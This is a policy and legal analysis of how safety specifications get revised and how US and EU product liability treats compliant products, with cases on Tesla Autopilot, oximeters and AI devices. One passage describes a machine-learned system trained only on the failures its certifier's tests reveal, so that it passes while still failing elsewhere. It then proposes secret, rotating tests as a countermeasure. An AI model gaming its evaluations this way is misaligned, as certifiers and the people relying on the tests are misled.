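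### Ways to change a specification

Legislation can bind every maker and cover products already in use, as the TCAS regulation did. But a law that names a particular technology soon needs amending. The European Commission had to change the TCAS regulation to allow ACAS Xa, a newer collision-avoidance system.

Agency guidance needs no vote and can include more technical detail. But it isn't binding, and it normally doesn't affect products already cleared. It can also stall, as the FDA's unfinished oximeter guidance has.

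If a European harmonised standard is inadequate, a member state or the European Parliament can make a formal objection. The Commission consults experts and may then withdraw or restrict the standard's listing in the Official Journal. Makers can still follow the standard, but doing so no longer gives them a presumption of conformity on the disputed point. In January 2015, after an objection from Germany, the Commission restricted the standard for earth-moving machinery because its clause on the driver's field of view did not ensure that drivers could see well enough. The procedure can end the legal protection that a bad clause gives makers before anyone agrees on a better clause. But injured people and their lawyers can't start it themselves and have to persuade a government or the Parliament to object.

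The AI Act also lets the Commission write "common specifications" if the standards bodies refuse its request, deliver too late, or produce standards that fall short. Following a common specification gives the same presumption of conformity, and a provider that departs from one must show that its own solution is at least equivalent. When the Commission lists a harmonised standard that covers the same requirements, it must repeal the common specification. Common specifications are mainly a way to fill the gap left by a missing standard, and they help less if a listed standard turns out to be wrong.

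In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards organizations, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver standards for the AI Act by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. In October 2025 a draft on quality management reached public consultation, and the two organizations adopted faster procedures, aiming to have the main standards available by the end of 2026. The delay was one reason the EU postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems. Even a finished standard creates no presumption of conformity until the Commission lists it.

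In the United States, medical device makers can ask the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the changes a maker expects to make, how it will test each one, and what risks they could bring. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the maker can later make those changes without a new application. For example, an oximeter maker could get advance approval to recalibrate its device as it collects data from more patients with dark skin.

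Such a plan can cut the wait for a change from years to weeks, but it covers only changes that somebody foresaw. It can also preserve a bad acceptance measure: if the plan tests each recalibration only by pooled ARMS, an update could pass while remaining just as biased. The FDA should therefore be able to reopen a plan when new evidence undermines its tests.

### Three objections to new rules

Engineers may fit a new rule too closely to the last accident, as happened with Waymo's first restrictions on freeway driving. The TCAS engineers reduced this risk by generating variants of known encounters with slightly different speeds, altitudes and rates of climb. While investigating Überlingen, they also found that the same flaw could arise when only one aircraft had TCAS. They might have missed this if they had looked only for encounters in which both aircraft received TCAS commands and one pilot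 disobeyed.

A new rule can also make an old one fail. Version 7.0's reversals were meant to protect pilots from others who disobeyed, but in simulations they sometimes brought two obedient crews closer together. When the engineers tried to correct this as well, testers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory found that the correction made things worse for obedient crews. The designers withdrew the correction because nobody had seen the original problem in real traffic.

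The laboratory analyzed about 8.4 million simulated encounters, many of them designed to be unusually difficult. Chludzinski reports these changes from version 7.0 to 7.1 for pairs of aircraft with TCAS:

| Pilots' behavior | Near-collisions removed | Near-collisions created |
|---|---|---|
| One pilot ignores TCAS | 648 | 40 |
| Both pilots obey | 0 | 23 |

Version 7.1 thus made obedient crews slightly less safe in some rare situations to protect them from disobedient ones. That was a reasonable trade, because pilots often ignored TCAS and most of the new near-collisions involved very fast climbs or descents and an unusual combination of equipment. However, the 648 and 40 don't measure how often either result would occur in normal traffic. A regulator should ask for the failures a revision adds as well as those it removes, because a maker that reports only the removed failures can make almost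 any revision look good.

The third objection is that makers will train to the measure. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by US insurers, began testing crashes in which only the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier. Manufacturers improved that corner. In 2016 the institute tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had earned its top rating on the driver's side, and only one performed well enough for the same rating.

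Developers of machine-learned systems can do this without intending to cheat. Suppose a driving system fails in 200 of 10,000 possible situations and a certifier tests it in 100 of them, chosen at random. The test will reveal about two failures. If training corrects only those two, the system will pass the same 100 tests on its second attempt but still fail in 198 situations. Certifiers can avoid this by keeping some tests secret and choosing new ones for each attempt. They can also add situations from recent incidents, which are harder for developers to anticipate.

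### Safety cases and UL 4600

A regulator can require a safety case, an evidence-based argument that a product is acceptably safe, instead of adding another fixed test after every accident. The new UN rules for driverless vehicles also require one. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, takes this approach. Its main author was Philip Koopman, the engineer who criticized Waymo's quick fixes. Under UL 4600, the maker has to present the safety case, have someone independent assess it, and keep checking it while the product is in use. The standard sets no pass mark for driving skill.

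UL 4600 uses safety performance indicators for these checks. Each one attaches a measurement and a threshold to a claim in the safety case. If a company claims that its cars wait for stopped school buses, the indicator could be the number of illegal passes per 10,000 encounters. Exceeding the threshold shows that the claim is false, even if no child has been hurt. The company then has to correct the cars, the claim or both.

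A similar indicator would have exposed the assumption that pilots obey TCAS, since airlines could check their flight recordings to see whether pilots did. It would have helped much less with oximeters, because hospitals rarely take the blood sample that would reveal a wrong reading. It would also have missed much of what went wrong in the Flash Crash, since no trading firm could see how all the others' algorithms would respond.

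Very rare disasters are also hard to track with indicators. Chabert and Drévillon's figures imply about 12 million flight hours a year in Europe. If the tolerable rate is one collision in a billion hours, Europe would expect one about every 80 years, which is too long to wait for a warning. Analysts have to count near-collisions instead and estimate how many would have been collisions. Chabert and Drévillon assumed one in ten. If that ratio is wrong, the indicator can be misleading even when the count is accurate.

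People can also write a safety case to justify a decision they have already made. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The type had a recent safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people responsible had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had been flying for 30 years, and had left many hazards unresolved. An independent assessor should therefore check the maker's evidence and also look for evidence against the main claims.

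### Who should revise, and when old certificates should lapse

The regulator that accepts certificates based on a specification should be responsible for revising it. A standards committee can write the technical text, but it may dissolve, as the US committee did, and its members often work for companies that would have to pay for the change. When credible evidence of a gap emerges, the regulator should have to publish a decision within a fixed period, either starting a revision or explaining why none is needed. The maker shouldn't wait for that decision before correcting its own internal requirements.

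Regulators can revise a specification after a harm only if they see incident data. Under the AI Act's rules, which Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER IX* reproduces, providers of high-risk systems must report a serious incident to a national authority within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must inform the authority before altering the system in a way that could affect the investigation. The authority can examine the provider's documents and training data, and sometimes its source code.

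The weakness is that a serious incident is defined as one that leads to harm, such as death or serious damage to health, so a near miss would usually go unreported. Apart from the accidents in Japan and at Überlingen, Chabert and Drévillon knew of eight occurrences of the reversal flaw in European airspace over five years, and chance alone had prevented a collision each time. These near misses were essential to estimating the risk. Providers should report near misses too, perhaps in monthly summaries, and standards committees and competing makers should see the reports with personal details and trade secrets removed. Companies will worry about lawsuits and bad publicity, but if each maker sees only its own incidents, a gap they all share will look like unrelated accidents.

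Each revision should also state when certificates under the old specification lapse. The TCAS regulation did this by setting one date for new aircraft and another for existing ones. Without such a date, an old approval can last almost indefinitely, as it did for parts of the Boeing 737 MAX that met rules from 1967. The AI Act will largely exempt high-risk systems already on the market when its rules begin to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. The exemption is fair to companies that couldn't have known the rules, but it gives them a reason to avoid improving old systems.

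How long a certificate should last depends on the danger and on how quickly makers can correct the product. A company that updates its whole fleet remotely may need only weeks once it has tested the correction. A hospital that has to replace thousands of oximeters may need years, and withdrawing them at once could leave patients without monitoring. In the meantime, the regulator can require warnings or restrict the riskiest uses. It should revoke a certificate immediately only if the danger is serious, no restriction is enough, and people have a safer alternative.

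The FDA could act much sooner to keep the weaknesses of old oximeters out of new ones. From the day a revised standard takes effect, the agency could refuse to accept devices that fail the new test as predicates for 510(k) clearance. Hospitals could keep using the oximeters they have, but makers could no longer cite those that fail to get new ones cleared. Congress might have to change the law first, because 510(k) clearance currently rests on comparison with devices already lawfully on sale.

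## Liability in the United States when the product complied

A revised specification protects future users, but someone already hurt usually has to sue for compensation. In most American courts, proof that a product met every applicable rule helps the maker but does not end the case. Such proof can end the case if the product is a medical device with full premarket approval. In some states, once the maker shows that it complied, the injured person must prove that the rule itself was inadequate.

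### Negligence and defect

State law governs most injury claims. In a negligence claim, the plaintiff (the person suing) must show that the maker failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the injury. A maker can also be strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of carelessness, if its product was defective. Courts recognize three kinds of defect:

- A manufacturing defect is a mistake in production that leaves a product short of its maker's own design specifications, as the Congressional Research Service (2014) defines it.
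- A design defect makes every unit unreasonably dangerous, even if the maker built each one exactly as intended.
- A warning defect is a missing or inadequate warning about a risk that the maker could have foreseen.

A product with a manufacturing defect fails to meet its specification (S in K, S ⊢ R), while one with a design defect may meet it completely. Most specification gaps therefore lead to claims about design or warnings.

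Courts test a design in two ways. Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in a use the maker intended or could foresee. Under the risk-utility test, the plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, and that leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. Judge Learned Hand put similar reasoning about negligence into a formula in 1947. A precaution is worth taking if

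B < P × L

where B is its cost, P is the probability of the accident it would prevent, and L is the resulting loss. Suppose a camera that checks whether the driver is watching the road costs $60 per car and prevents a $10 million accident in one car out of 50,000. P × L is then $200, so the maker should install it. If it prevents such an accident in only one car out of 500,000, P × L is $20, and leaving it out is reasonable. A regulator that studied these figures and chose not to require the camera gives a jury good evidence about the design. A regulator that never considered the question gives it almost none.

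### Why compliance is only evidence

Courts usually follow section 4 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a summary of the law published in 1998 by the American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers, judges and scholars. Under section 4, if a product's design or warnings break an applicable safety rule, the product is defective with respect to the risk the rule was meant to reduce. If the design and warnings comply, the court must take that into account, but it can still find a defect. *A Comparative Analysis of Minnesota Products Liability Law* (Steenson, 1998) compares the Restatement with Minnesota law section by section.

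The difference makes sense because safety rules are usually minimums. They can also be old, as some of the 737 MAX's were, and regulators may lack information that the maker has. Under the official commentary on section 4, compliance can occasionally settle the matter, for example when a recent standard addresses the exact issue in dispute and the agency examined it thoroughly. The torts scholar Mark Geistfeld similarly distinguishes regulations that set a minimum from those that fully resolve a safety question. If the United States had adopted the UN's formula for cars that cut in, a maker could argue that regulators had already decided which of those collisions a car must avoid, but it could not argue this about a stopped school bus, which the formula doesn't cover.

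### Vehicles: when a federal choice blocks a claim

Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, can stop a claim before it reaches a jury. The federal vehicle safety statute bars states from setting their own standard for an aspect of performance that a federal standard covers, unless the two are identical. But it also preserves injury claims. Under 49 U.S.C. 30103(e), compliance with a federal standard "does not exempt a person from liability at common law", the law developed through judges' decisions.

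Despite that clause, the Supreme Court held in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) that a claim could still fail if it conflicted with the purpose of a federal standard. Alexis Geier was injured in 1992 in a 1987 Honda Accord with seat belts but no airbag, and argued that the missing airbag was a design defect. The federal standard for that model year required only some of a maker's cars to have airbags or other automatic protection, and let the maker choose among them. The Department of Transportation wanted a gradual introduction and a mix of devices, partly to learn which worked best and partly to avoid a public backlash. A state-law duty to put airbags in every such car would have defeated that plan, so five of the nine justices held that federal law preempted the claim.

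In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), the Court allowed a very similar claim. Thanh Williamson died in a collision while wearing a lap belt in an inner rear seat of a 1993 Mazda minivan. Her family argued that the seat should also have had a shoulder belt. The federal standard let manufacturers install either type of belt in that position, and Mazda argued that this choice protected it, as the choice of restraints had protected Honda. But the department had allowed lap belts mainly because it doubted that shoulder belts in those seats were worth their cost. It had no plan that depended on some vehicles having only lap belts, so a jury verdict requiring shoulder belts would not have frustrated any important federal objective.

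A maker that relies on *Geier* therefore has to show why the regulator gave it a choice. A regulator's silence is rarely enough to defeat a claim. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Court allowed a claim over a boat engine without a propeller guard, although the Coast Guard had considered requiring guards and decided against it. Makers of automated driving systems are in a weaker position than Honda because no federal standard covers most of what their software does. If courts treat the federal standard for automatic emergency braking as a minimum once it takes effect, claims that a car should have braked better than the standard requires will probably survive.

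Federal approval of an aircraft design doesn't automatically block a claim. In *Sikkelee v. Precision Airmotive* (2016), a federal appeals court rejected the argument that federal aviation law displaces all state standards for aircraft design. In the main lawsuit over the Ethiopian Airlines crash, Boeing accepted liability in 2021 for compensating the families, so the court did not have to decide how far compliance would protect the company.

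### Medical devices: clearance and approval

Federal law forbids states from imposing safety requirements on a medical device that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. Whether an injury claim imposes such a requirement depends heavily on how the device reached the market.

Lora Lohr needed emergency surgery in 1990 after her Medtronic pacemaker failed, allegedly because of a defective wire. The FDA had cleared the device through the 510(k) process. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that her design claim could proceed, because the FDA had compared the device with an earlier one and had not required any particular design. The Court noted that the agency spent an average of 20 hours on a 510(k) review and 1,200 hours on a full premarket approval.

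Charles Riegel was injured in 1996 when a Medtronic balloon catheter burst in his artery. The catheter had full premarket approval, which the FDA grants after weighing a device's risks and benefits, and which requires the maker to keep to the approved design. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law preempted the claims, because a jury's finding that the catheter should have been safer would add a state requirement to the federal ones. A patient can still bring a "parallel" claim, which seeks compensation under state law for the maker's breach of a federal requirement, but this claim fails if the maker complied.

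Lohr applies to most AI-enabled devices. Of the 903 devices in Ren, Fraser and Caiani's recall study, 877, or 97 percent, had 510(k) clearance. If cleared diagnostic software misses a patient's tumor, the patient can therefore argue that a safer design was available. The maker can offer the clearance as evidence but cannot rely on it to end the case. Judges sometimes exclude even that evidence, because jurors may mistake a finding of equivalence for a finding of safety.

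There are exceptions, because the FDA also writes specific rules for some types of cleared device. In *Papike v. Tambrands* (1997), a federal appeals court held that detailed FDA rules on tampon labels preempted a claim for inadequate warnings. The FDA also sets special controls for new kinds of moderate-risk device that reach the market through the De Novo route, in which it reviews the risks directly. In 2024 a federal court in Louisiana held that such controls preempted claims over a Dexcom glucose monitor. An AI developer could make the same argument if the FDA had set a specific performance requirement for its type of software.

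No published ruling from 2025 or 2026 seems to decide whether federal law preempts an injury claim over a device's AI software. The Oakland oximeter suit might have produced guidance on clearance, but Medtronic settled. It is also unclear how *Riegel* applies to an approved device with a predetermined change control plan. The decision relied partly on the rule that a maker generally can't change an approved design without permission. If the FDA has already authorized a type of update, a patient could argue that a state duty to install such an update sooner requires only what the maker was already free to do.

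### States that presume a compliant product is safe

Some states give compliance more weight than the Restatement does. In Texas, a manufacturer is presumed not liable for a product's design if it shows that the design complied with mandatory federal safety standards. Voluntary standards don't count. The federal standards must have applied when the product was made and "governed the product risk that allegedly caused harm" (Casemine, *Tex. Civ. Prac. & Rem. Code § 82.008*).

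The plaintiff can rebut the presumption by proving either that the federal standard was inadequate to protect the public from unreasonable risk, or that the maker withheld or misrepresented information relevant to the government's judgment that the standard was adequate. Similar rules apply to products that need federal approval before sale, according to FindLaw's *Compliance with Government Standards*, but the law doesn't protect makers from claims over manufacturing defects.

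The first way became much harder in 2024, with *American Honda v. Milburn*. Sarah Milburn was paralyzed when the Honda Odyssey she was riding in as an Uber passenger crashed. Her seat had a two-part belt, and she had fastened only one part. She argued that the design was "dangerously unclear, confusing, counter intuitive, and misleading", and a jury found for her. The Texas Supreme Court threw out the award of about $26 million. Honda had met the federal standard, which allowed such belts, and the majority held that Milburn had to prove the standard itself inadequate, which she could not do just by showing that people misused this particular belt.

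The dissent objected that the majority's test was impossible to satisfy and so turned a rebuttable presumption into a conclusive one. That may be too strong, but the test requires evidence that an individual seldom has, such as the nationwide injury rate under the standard and the cost of a better one. A plaintiff might also lose after showing that a standard fails one group of users badly, because it protects the public reasonably well overall.

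The second way is difficult too. In *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), the Supreme Court held that federal law preempts claims that a company defrauded the FDA. A federal appeals court later applied this reasoning to a similar Texas law on drug warnings, holding that a plaintiff couldn't use alleged fraud to rebut the presumption unless the FDA itself had found fraud.

The presumption is much less useful to AI developers than *Milburn* suggests, because they rarely have a mandatory federal standard to rely on. Waymo could not use its cars' compliance with brake and airbag standards to raise the presumption in a case about passing a school bus. FDA clearance may not help a device maker either. In a 2014 case about a pelvic mesh implant, a federal judge applying Texas law rejected the presumption because the 510(k) process was not a safety standard.

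Florida has a similar presumption in favor of a maker that complied with relevant federal or state rules, according to the Florida Senate's *Government rules defense* (2025). If the maker broke a relevant rule designed to prevent the harm, and compliance was a condition of selling the product, the law instead presumes that the product is defective and the maker liable, according to FindLaw's *Government rules defense* (2025). Tesla did not cite this law in its main post-trial motion in the Autopilot case it lost in Florida.

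### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on a two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot kept the car in its lane and controlled its speed, up to a limit of 45 mph on that road. McGee pressed the accelerator and took the car to 62 mph. He dropped his phone, reached down for it, and drove through a stop sign into a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the Tahoe.

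The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the pretrial evidence. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it neither warned McGee about them nor braked. Its manual restricted automated steering to highways and limited-access roads with an attentive driver, yet the software let McGee use it on this road. Autopilot had locked him out for inattention 23 times in three months. He often regained access by pulling over, shifting into park and then back into drive.

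The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have kept Autopilot off roads it was not designed for, monitored drivers better, and made the car brake for the hazards it had detected. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, the victims were bystanders, unlike those in earlier Autopilot cases. They had never agreed to Tesla's warnings or had a chance to read them.

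In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) replied that the car met or exceeded industry standards and that the plaintiffs had identified no driver-monitoring regulation that the car violated. More than 70 models offered driver assistance in 2019, but only the Cadillac CT6 restricted it to mapped roads, and only four cars monitored drivers with a camera. Emergency braking was then designed for vehicles directly ahead in the same lane, and Tesla argued that braking for objects elsewhere would cause dangerous false alarms. It also argued that McGee alone caused the crash, because he had his foot on the accelerator and admitted that he would have avoided the crash if he had watched the road.

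Tesla's point about false alarms is a serious objection to the braking claim, because the alternative design might have caused other crashes. Its comparison with other makers is weaker. Industry practice is evidence of what is reasonable, but a whole industry can be slow to adopt a precaution, and the Cadillac showed that restricting a system to certain roads was possible. Tesla answered that the Cadillac was a different kind of product, built for hands-free driving. But Tesla's own manual described conditions in which drivers should not use Autopilot, and the National Transportation Safety Board had already recommended that Tesla enforce such limits. No federal requirement applied to Autopilot, so "compliant" here mostly means that Tesla did what its competitors did.

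In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible. It put the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million, so Tesla's share was

0.33 × $129 million ≈ $42.6 million

of which $19.5 million went to Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo. Florida generally makes each party pay only for its own share of the fault, so Tesla did not have to cover McGee's. But the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, for a total of about $243 million. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

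Compliance matters more to the punitive award, because Florida requires conduct showing "a reckless disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter". In February 2025, in *Tesla v. Banner*, a Florida appeals court refused to allow a punitive claim over another Autopilot crash, finding that the system was state of the art and complied with all industry and regulatory standards. Bloom declined to follow that decision because the plaintiffs in her case had evidence that Tesla knew of the danger and could have fixed it.

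Tesla has appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit. In July 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argued that meeting industry standards should rule out punitive damages, and also objected to the amount. Florida normally limits punitive damages to three times compensatory damages. The judge applied this limit to the full $129 million in compensatory damages, which allows $387 million. The Chamber argues that the limit applies only to Tesla's share, which would allow about $128 million. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to overturn the verdict or at least reduce the punitive award, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The appeal was still pending in August, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides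 v. Tesla Inc* (2026). The punitive award looks more vulnerable than the finding of a defect, because it requires much stronger proof and conflicts with a Florida decision on very similar facts.

Before the trial, the plaintiffs also suggested that a mistake in AI software might count as a manufacturing defect. Bloom rejected this because they had no evidence that McGee's copy of Autopilot differed from the intended design. Her reasoning would make most failures of machine-learned systems design defects, since every copy has the same weights. A manufacturing claim would better fit a car whose update was corrupted during installation. The distinction matters in Texas because the presumption there applies to design claims but not to manufacturing claims.

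### When software is a product

Tesla's software came inside a car, which is plainly a product, but it is less clear whether strict liability applies to software that people download or use through a website. The Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property sold or distributed for use or consumption, but it includes other things, such as electricity, if their distribution and use are similar enough. Courts have long been reluctant to apply strict liability to ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim by people who became severely ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia.

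In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), another appeals court held that a risk score used in New Jersey bail decisions was not a product under that state's law. The score was neither tangible nor distributed commercially, and the court considered it closer to information and guidance.

In more recent rulings, judges have looked at the feature that allegedly caused the harm. In litigation over social media and teenagers, a federal judge in California held in 2023 that some features, such as parental controls and age checks, could support product liability claims. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (May 2025), a federal judge in Florida applied similar reasoning to a suit by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died by suicide after becoming deeply attached to a Character.AI chatbot. The judge allowed product claims based on the app's design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not claims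 based on the ideas it expressed. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

This division is harder to apply to a language model than to a social network. A missing age check is clearly part of the design, but a model's tendency to encourage a suicidal user results from its training and also consists of what it says. As of late 2026, no federal appeals court or state supreme court seems to have settled the question for chatbots. If a system is not a product, its developer can still face a negligence claim and may lose a defense, because laws like the Texas presumption apply only to product liability cases.

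### A decision path

Someone assessing a claim can take the questions in this order.

1. **Which approval did the product have?** If it was a medical device with full premarket approval, a claim about its design or warnings will probably fail unless the maker broke a federal requirement. If it had 510(k) clearance, or the maker certified it, the claim can usually continue. For a De Novo device, check whether the FDA set a specific requirement on the point in dispute.
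2. **Which federal rule covered the risk?** If none did, preemption is unlikely. If the product broke a rule, that breach may itself establish a defect. If it complied, find out why the regulator wrote the rule as it did. A minimum standard usually leaves the claim alive, as in *Williamson*, but a choice that the regulator deliberately protected can block it, as in *Geier*.
3. **Which claim fits the failure?** A faulty copy suggests a manufacturing defect, and a fault in every copy suggests a design defect. If the software may not be a product, add negligence. Product liability generally doesn't cover purely financial losses, so an investor hurt by a trading algorithm would have to look to contract or securities law.
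4. **Which state's law applies?** Check whether it presumes that a compliant product is safe, whether the presumption covers this risk, and what evidence would rebut it. Then check how the state divides fault and limits punitive damages.

Suppose a driverless taxi in Texas passes a stopped school bus and hits a child. Because no federal standard covers that behavior, neither preemption nor the Texas presumption is likely to protect the company. The family could claim that the software's design was defective and that the company was negligent because the taxi broke the state's school-bus law. If the child were instead a passenger, hurt because a seat belt that met the federal standard was confusing to use, the family would have to overcome *Milburn*.

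## Liability in Europe when the product complied

The European Union has had a common rule on defective products since 1985, whereas in the United States an injured person's chances against the maker of a compliant product depend heavily on the state. Under the EU rule, the maker of a defective product is liable without proof of carelessness, and meeting every safety rule does not by itself excuse the maker. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) keeps both principles and applies to products that makers put on the market, or that a business first puts into use, after 8 December 2026. The 1985 directive still covers products on the market before then.

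### Software as a product

Lawyers long disagreed about whether the 1985 directive covered software. The new directive includes software in its definition of a product. In the preamble, the European Parliament and Council state that this includes AI systems, whether people install them or use them over the internet, and that the developer counts as the manufacturer.

Under the directive, people can claim compensation for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of private data. As in the United States, they cannot claim for purely financial loss. They also cannot claim for discrimination, so a job applicant rejected by biased software could not use the directive.

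It also excludes information, which makes chatbots a difficult case. In *Krone* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its column wrongly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. Someone injured by following a chatbot's medical advice could argue that the harm came from how the software works. The Court has apparently not yet decided such a case.

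Free and open-source software falls outside the directive if nobody develops or supplies it commercially. But a company that builds such software into a product it sells is liable for the software's defects. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and markets it is liable as its manufacturer. People harmed by a model built from downloaded weights may therefore have someone to sue, even if the original developer can no longer recall the weights.

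### The test for a defect

A product is defective if it lacks "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or the safety that EU or national law requires. Judges ask what the public at large may expect, and they must consider all the circumstances. These include foreseeable use, the needs of the intended users, the effects of other products, any ability to keep learning after sale, safety rules, and official interventions. An order under Article 82 of the AI Act against a compliant but risky system would therefore be relevant evidence.

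In the notation K, S ⊢ R, the court compares the product mainly with R, what people need from it, and treats the specification S as evidence. Consider an oximeter that meets the limit on pooled error but reads too high on dark skin. A patient could argue that the public is entitled to expect a medical device to work on people of every skin color. A warning would not necessarily protect the maker from liability, because under the directive's preamble a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. The maker could answer that no oximeter is exact. The court would then have to decide how large a difference is too large, without a numerical limit in the directive.

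Neither a recall nor the release of a better version proves by itself that the earlier product was defective. If either did, makers would have a reason to delay recalls and improvements.

### Why compliance creates no presumption of safety

A court must presume a defect if the claimant shows that the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. This includes a failure to log data as the law required. The maker can try to rebut the presumption. Failing to follow a voluntary harmonised standard does not trigger the presumption, since the maker may have met the legal requirement in another way.

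No provision of the directive presumes that a compliant product is safe. The claimant already has to prove a defect, so the maker of a compliant product starts with the advantage, though makers may still find the rules lopsided. A presumption of safety would matter only if, as in Texas, it made the claimant prove something more, such as that the standard itself was inadequate. The maker also usually knows far more about the product than the injured person does, and the directive's presumptions are meant to reduce the claimant's disadvantage.

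Breaching a safety rule is stronger evidence of a defect than compliance is of safety, because safety rules in Europe, as in the United States, are usually minimums and may miss a risk. Meeting a harmonised standard doesn't change this, because the presumption of conformity it creates only concerns the legal requirements for sale.

### Proving a defect in a learned system

A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company fails to disclose the evidence, the court must presume a defect. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if proof is excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The preamble gives machine learning as an example of technology that can make proof this difficult, and the claimant does not have to explain how the system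 works.

The lower standard of proof could decide a case about pulse oximeters. In the English hospital study, the devices missed low oxygen 2.3 to 7.1 times as often in patients with dark skin as in patients with light skin. If the groups were otherwise alike, the probability that the difference between them, rather than ordinary error, accounts for a particular missed case is

(r − 1) / r

where r is the ratio. This gives 57 percent for the device with the smallest ratio and 86 percent for the one with the largest. Neither would satisfy a court that demands near certainty, but both would pass if "likely" means more probable than not. The directive doesn't define the word. The patient would also have to show that the missed reading led to the injury.

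### Two defenses that are easy to confuse

A maker is not liable if it proves that compliance with legal requirements caused the defect, or that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available. Lawyers call the second the development-risk defense. Neither defense applies merely because the product passed its tests.

Suppose a company sells a machine-learned program that detects melanoma in photographs. The company follows a voluntary harmonised standard that requires such programs to find 95 percent of the melanomas in a test set of 1,000, of which 50 are on dark skin. The program finds 925 of the 950 on lighter skin but only 35 of the 50 on dark skin. It passes with 96 percent overall, although it misses 30 percent of the melanomas on dark skin. A patient whose melanoma the program missed then sues.

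The legal-compliance defense should fail because the law didn't require the company to use the standard, and nothing in the standard required the program to do badly on dark skin. The company's best reply is that harmonised standards form part of EU law, as the Court of Justice held in *James Elliott* (2016), so following one is compliance with a legal requirement. Even if a court accepted that, the standard set only a minimum, and the company was free to do better. The defense suits cases where a rule leaves the maker no safe way to comply. For example, if a regulation fixed the exact score at which the program must report a melanoma and set it too high, complying would make the program miss cancers.

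The development-risk defense also fails, because the company could have found the problem by counting the results for dark skin separately. Courts judge this defense against the most advanced accessible knowledge, regardless of what the company knew or what the standard required it to check.

A harder case is the simulated car that failed to brake properly for pedestrians crossing from left to right. Even if nobody would have predicted this fault, the legal question is whether anyone could have discovered it, and researchers did so with an automated search. The maker would have a stronger defense if no search method available at the time could have found it.

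Even then, a court might hold that makers already know that learned systems have unpredictable faults. In 1995 Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected the defense in a case about an exploding mineral water bottle. The bottler may have been unable to detect the tiny crack, but the industry knew that such cracks occurred. The directive's preamble supports a similar approach to AI, because it would hold makers liable for harm if they designed a product that can develop unexpected behavior. Applied fully, however, this reasoning would almost eliminate the defense for learned systems, and lawmakers did not exclude them from it.

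Member states may keep existing laws that remove the defense, or remove it for specific categories of product. The law firm Reed Smith's survey, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), reports that Finland will continue to exclude the defense and Germany will keep it except for genetically engineered products.

### Updates and continuing control

A maker can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. The directive removes this defense if the defect was caused by software, an update, or the lack of an update needed for safety, and the cause was within the maker's control. A maker keeps control for as long as it can supply updates itself or through another company. Waymo introduced its school-bus fault in an update to cars already on the road. Under the directive, a maker in that position could not defend itself by showing that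 the cars were safe when it first released them.

The directive doesn't oblige makers to supply updates, but it can make them pay for the harm if they don't. A maker that supplied an update is not liable for harm caused by the owner's failure to install it.

Continuing control also affects the development-risk defense, which under the directive depends on the state of knowledge when the product reached the market "or" while it was within the maker's control. A maker could read this as a choice and rely on what was unknown at launch. But the preamble mentions only the period of control, which suggests that the maker has to keep up with the science until that period ends. On that reading, a company that could still update its oximeters after the December 2020 study would have had trouble claiming that nobody could have discovered the bias.

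Claims normally expire 10 years after the product reaches the market, or 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. A substantial modification restarts the period, even if it comes from an update or the system's own learning. Since the law treats a substantially modified product as new, a major update could also bring an older AI system under the new directive.

### Which countries have adopted it

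Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Reed Smith found this position in late summer:

| Stage | Member states |
|---|---|
| Completed | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps taken | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
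| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

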